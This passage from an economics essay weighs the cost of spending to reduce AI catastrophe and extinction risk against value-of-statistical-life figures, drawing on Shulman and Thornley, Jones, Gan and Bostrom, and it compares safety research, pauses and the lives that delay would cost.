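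They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might spare up to four-ninths of the population, each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 points. They then make the sum deliberately unfavourable to their own proposal, with a low VSL of $7 million, a 7% discount rate, all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end:

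330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The measures easily pass a cost-benefit test. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley use the kind of value that health services place on a year of healthy life, $100,000, and get a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure American analysts have often used, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the measures as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of them would still pass individually.

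Only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. Most of it would go to pandemic defences, which are much easier to justify. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, even if nothing worse ever happens. There is no comparable record of damage from AI, but on the same unfavourable assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

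### Jones's much larger budget

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gets a far bigger number for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

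The model can also recommend spending nothing. That happens, roughly, when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

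Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year. The 65% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, such as an extinction risk between 0% and 2%, so it isn't the probability that his recommendation is right.

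The optimal level of spending on AI catastrophe risk also depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Jones reports an optimum of 8.3% of GDP at $5 million per life and 20.2% at $15 million. Solving his equation for other values gives zero below about $2.4 million and about 39% of GDP at $100 million.

To make such sums seem less strange, Jones compares them with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison only weakly supports valuing a life at $10 million, because the implied value depends on how much risk the spending prevented. Four per cent of GDP was about $3,400 per person. If that prevented a further 0.3% risk of death, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life, and if it prevented a tenth of that risk, they paid $11 million. Jones also sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

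### Where a fixed price per life breaks down

Economists measure the VSL using changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of similar size: 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year. The VSL is harder to apply to larger risks. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. People can spread that cost over decades, but their lifetime resources limit how much they can pay.

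An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes it possible to estimate when this starts to matter. In it, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and in one version each extra dollar becomes less valuable in inverse proportion to the square of consumption. Someone with those preferences would give up a share *w* of their consumption, for the rest of their life, to escape an immediate risk of death *p*, where

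*w* = 6*p* / (1 + 6*p*)

A fixed VSL would give simply 6*p*.

| Risk removed | Share of consumption at a fixed VSL | Share with Jones's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 300% | 75% |

So a VSL is reasonable for valuing the 0.1-point cut, and even for Jones's 1% risk. For a 10% risk, it overstates what people would pay by more than half, and for the largest risks its results are meaningless.

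Applying a value of a statistical life (VSL) to AI catastrophe can produce figures too large to be meaningful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development schedule with a later start. In a scenario taken from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The delay cuts that chance to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If losing control killed everyone, a VSL of $14 million would make the reduction worth about $3.2 quadrillion to Americans, or about a century of US GDP. Gan doesn't convert the risk into money, and doesn't need to, because anyone who believed the scenario would give up 13% of their AI services to cut the risk of catastrophe by 67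 percentage points.

Estimates of the cost of human extinction can also vary with the value placed on each life. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* estimates this cost at $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, and the other method values each life at $50,000. The two methods give similar results only because $50,000 is so low. At $1.2 million per life, Viscusi and Masterman's average for upper-middle-income countries, 8 billion deaths would cost about 20 times the world's total wealth.

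### When everyone dies at once

An ordinary VSL is based on the assumption that the rest of the world carries on after someone dies. A person who dies in a car crash can leave money to their children, so Viscusi's formula subtracts the value of a bequest from their loss. If the heirs die too, there is no such value to subtract, so people should be willing to pay more to reduce a risk of extinction than an equal risk of dying on the road, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

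Jones admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people would disagree, because survivors in the second case can rebuild and have children. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, explains how much depends on whether one thinks future people lose anything by never being born. If they do, extinction destroys far more than the lives of those now alive. When Jones counts just one future generation, as large as today's population, the best budget in his main case rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

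Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future people out of their case for spending. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future people would have to impose huge costs on its citizens for minuscule cuts in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley think the interests of living people already justify most of the useful spending. Citizens who want to go further, for instance by building refuges from which survivors could restart civilization, can still persuade others to pay for them.

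Willingness to pay could also fall as the danger grows. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who expect humanity to die out become more impatient because they are less likely to see the future they would be protecting, and that this explains why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes. A government that based its spending solely on the public's willingness to pay might therefore spend the least on prevention when the threat was greatest.

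### The lives that delay would cost

All these sums leave out the patients who would die while a pause held up better treatments. For a pause of *t* years,

net benefit = *V* × (*N* × *cut in risk* − *t* × *L*) − *C*

where *V* is the price per life, *N* is the population, *L* is the number of deaths that AI would prevent each year, and *C* is everything else the pause costs. If the bracket is negative, the pause loses lives and no value of *V* can rescue it.

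A one-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 expected American lives. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of the roughly 3 million American deaths each year, delaying it would lead to 150,000 deaths, and the pause would save 190,000 lives on balance. At 20%, the delay would lead to 600,000 deaths, for a net loss of 260,000 lives. The pause saves lives on balance only if AI would prevent less than about 11% of deaths.

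Counting years of life instead of lives can make the pause worthwhile again. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the average American has about 44 years left, and a 75-year-old has fewer than 12. If the patients AI would save are mostly about 75 and would gain only those years, a pause that leads to 600,000 of their deaths loses 7 million years of life and saves 15 million. The pause becomes a mistake again if AI would give each patient more than about 25 extra years.

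Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that it would give them far more. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years now. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

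(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is a poor guide to a pause of a few years. It also rests on valuing the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. His later models allow for this and for safety research that makes a launch less dangerous over time. In these models, the best choice is usually to wait for months or a few years, ideally once the system exists and researchers can study it. The best wait is longer if the initial risk is high, unless research is so slow that waiting achieves nothing.

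On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that such a calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would still quote it as an argument for developing superintelligence quickly. Bostrom replied that he was examining only the interests of people alive today, and wasn't claiming that nothing else matters.

In Jones's earlier paper, the risk people would accept also depends heavily on whether AI improves medicine. With the preferences in the table above, they would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for economic growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. If AI also halved the death rate, they would accept 29%. The increase is so large because extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away.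 But in some cases in *The Economics of p(doom)*, people would prefer not to develop such powerful AI at all. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024) includes economic growth that would happen without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

The medical benefits may also come slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains require automating nearly every step of a process, whereas an attacker needs to damage only one weak link. For example, a drug that AI designs in a day still has to go through trials. If the benefits take decades to reach most patients, most of the deaths caused by a one-year pause are also decades away and count for less after discounting.

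Some safety measures need not delay AI, such as paying more researchers or taking computing power from a company's customers instead of from the development of new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of taking computing power from customers. In its scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the most dangerous 18 months, and new capabilities arrive on time. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These estimates rely on forecasters' judgments, but they show that the lives lost by waiting are an argument against pauses more than against safety research.

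### What a programme would have to achieve

For spending that doesn't slow AI down, it is possible to turn the sum around, as Stewart and Mueller did for air marshals, and ask how large a cut in the risk would justify a given cost:

break-even cut = cost / (population × price per life)

The table gives the answers for the deaths of all Americans, without discounting.

| Cost of the programme | At $100,000 per life | At $14 million | At $100 million |
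|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| $400 billion | 1 in 85 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 85,000 |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 11,000 |

If the risk of extinction is 1%, a $10 billion research programme is worthwhile at every price per life in the table as long as it removes at least 3% of that risk. This conclusion holds despite the inconsistency in existing policy. Even an official who refused to pay more per life saved than steering columns cost would find it hard to defend accepting a risk of that size while spending nothing on AI safety.

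The case for spending 1% of GDP a year doesn't hold up in the same way. At $14 million per life, the $3.1 trillion programme would have to remove about a fifteenth of a 1% risk to justify its cost, which seems achievable. At $100,000 per life, it would have to remove nine times the whole risk. Even the $400 billion programme wouldn't be worth its cost at that value if AI were the only danger it reduced.

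Some charities in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000, an even lower price that a critic could use as the benchmark. Applying it only to American lives would be unfair, because extinction would also kill the people those charities help. If all 8 billion people are counted, a $10 billion programme matches the charities' cost per expected life saved if it cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 4,000.

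These calculations take the size of the reduction in risk as given, though it is their least certain number. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a thousand worlds like this one and judging that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leave out what it would gain by doing so. If the true reduction were a thousandth of Shulman and Thornley's estimate, the value of the programme would fall a thousandfold, just as it would if the value per life dropped from $100 million to $100,000.
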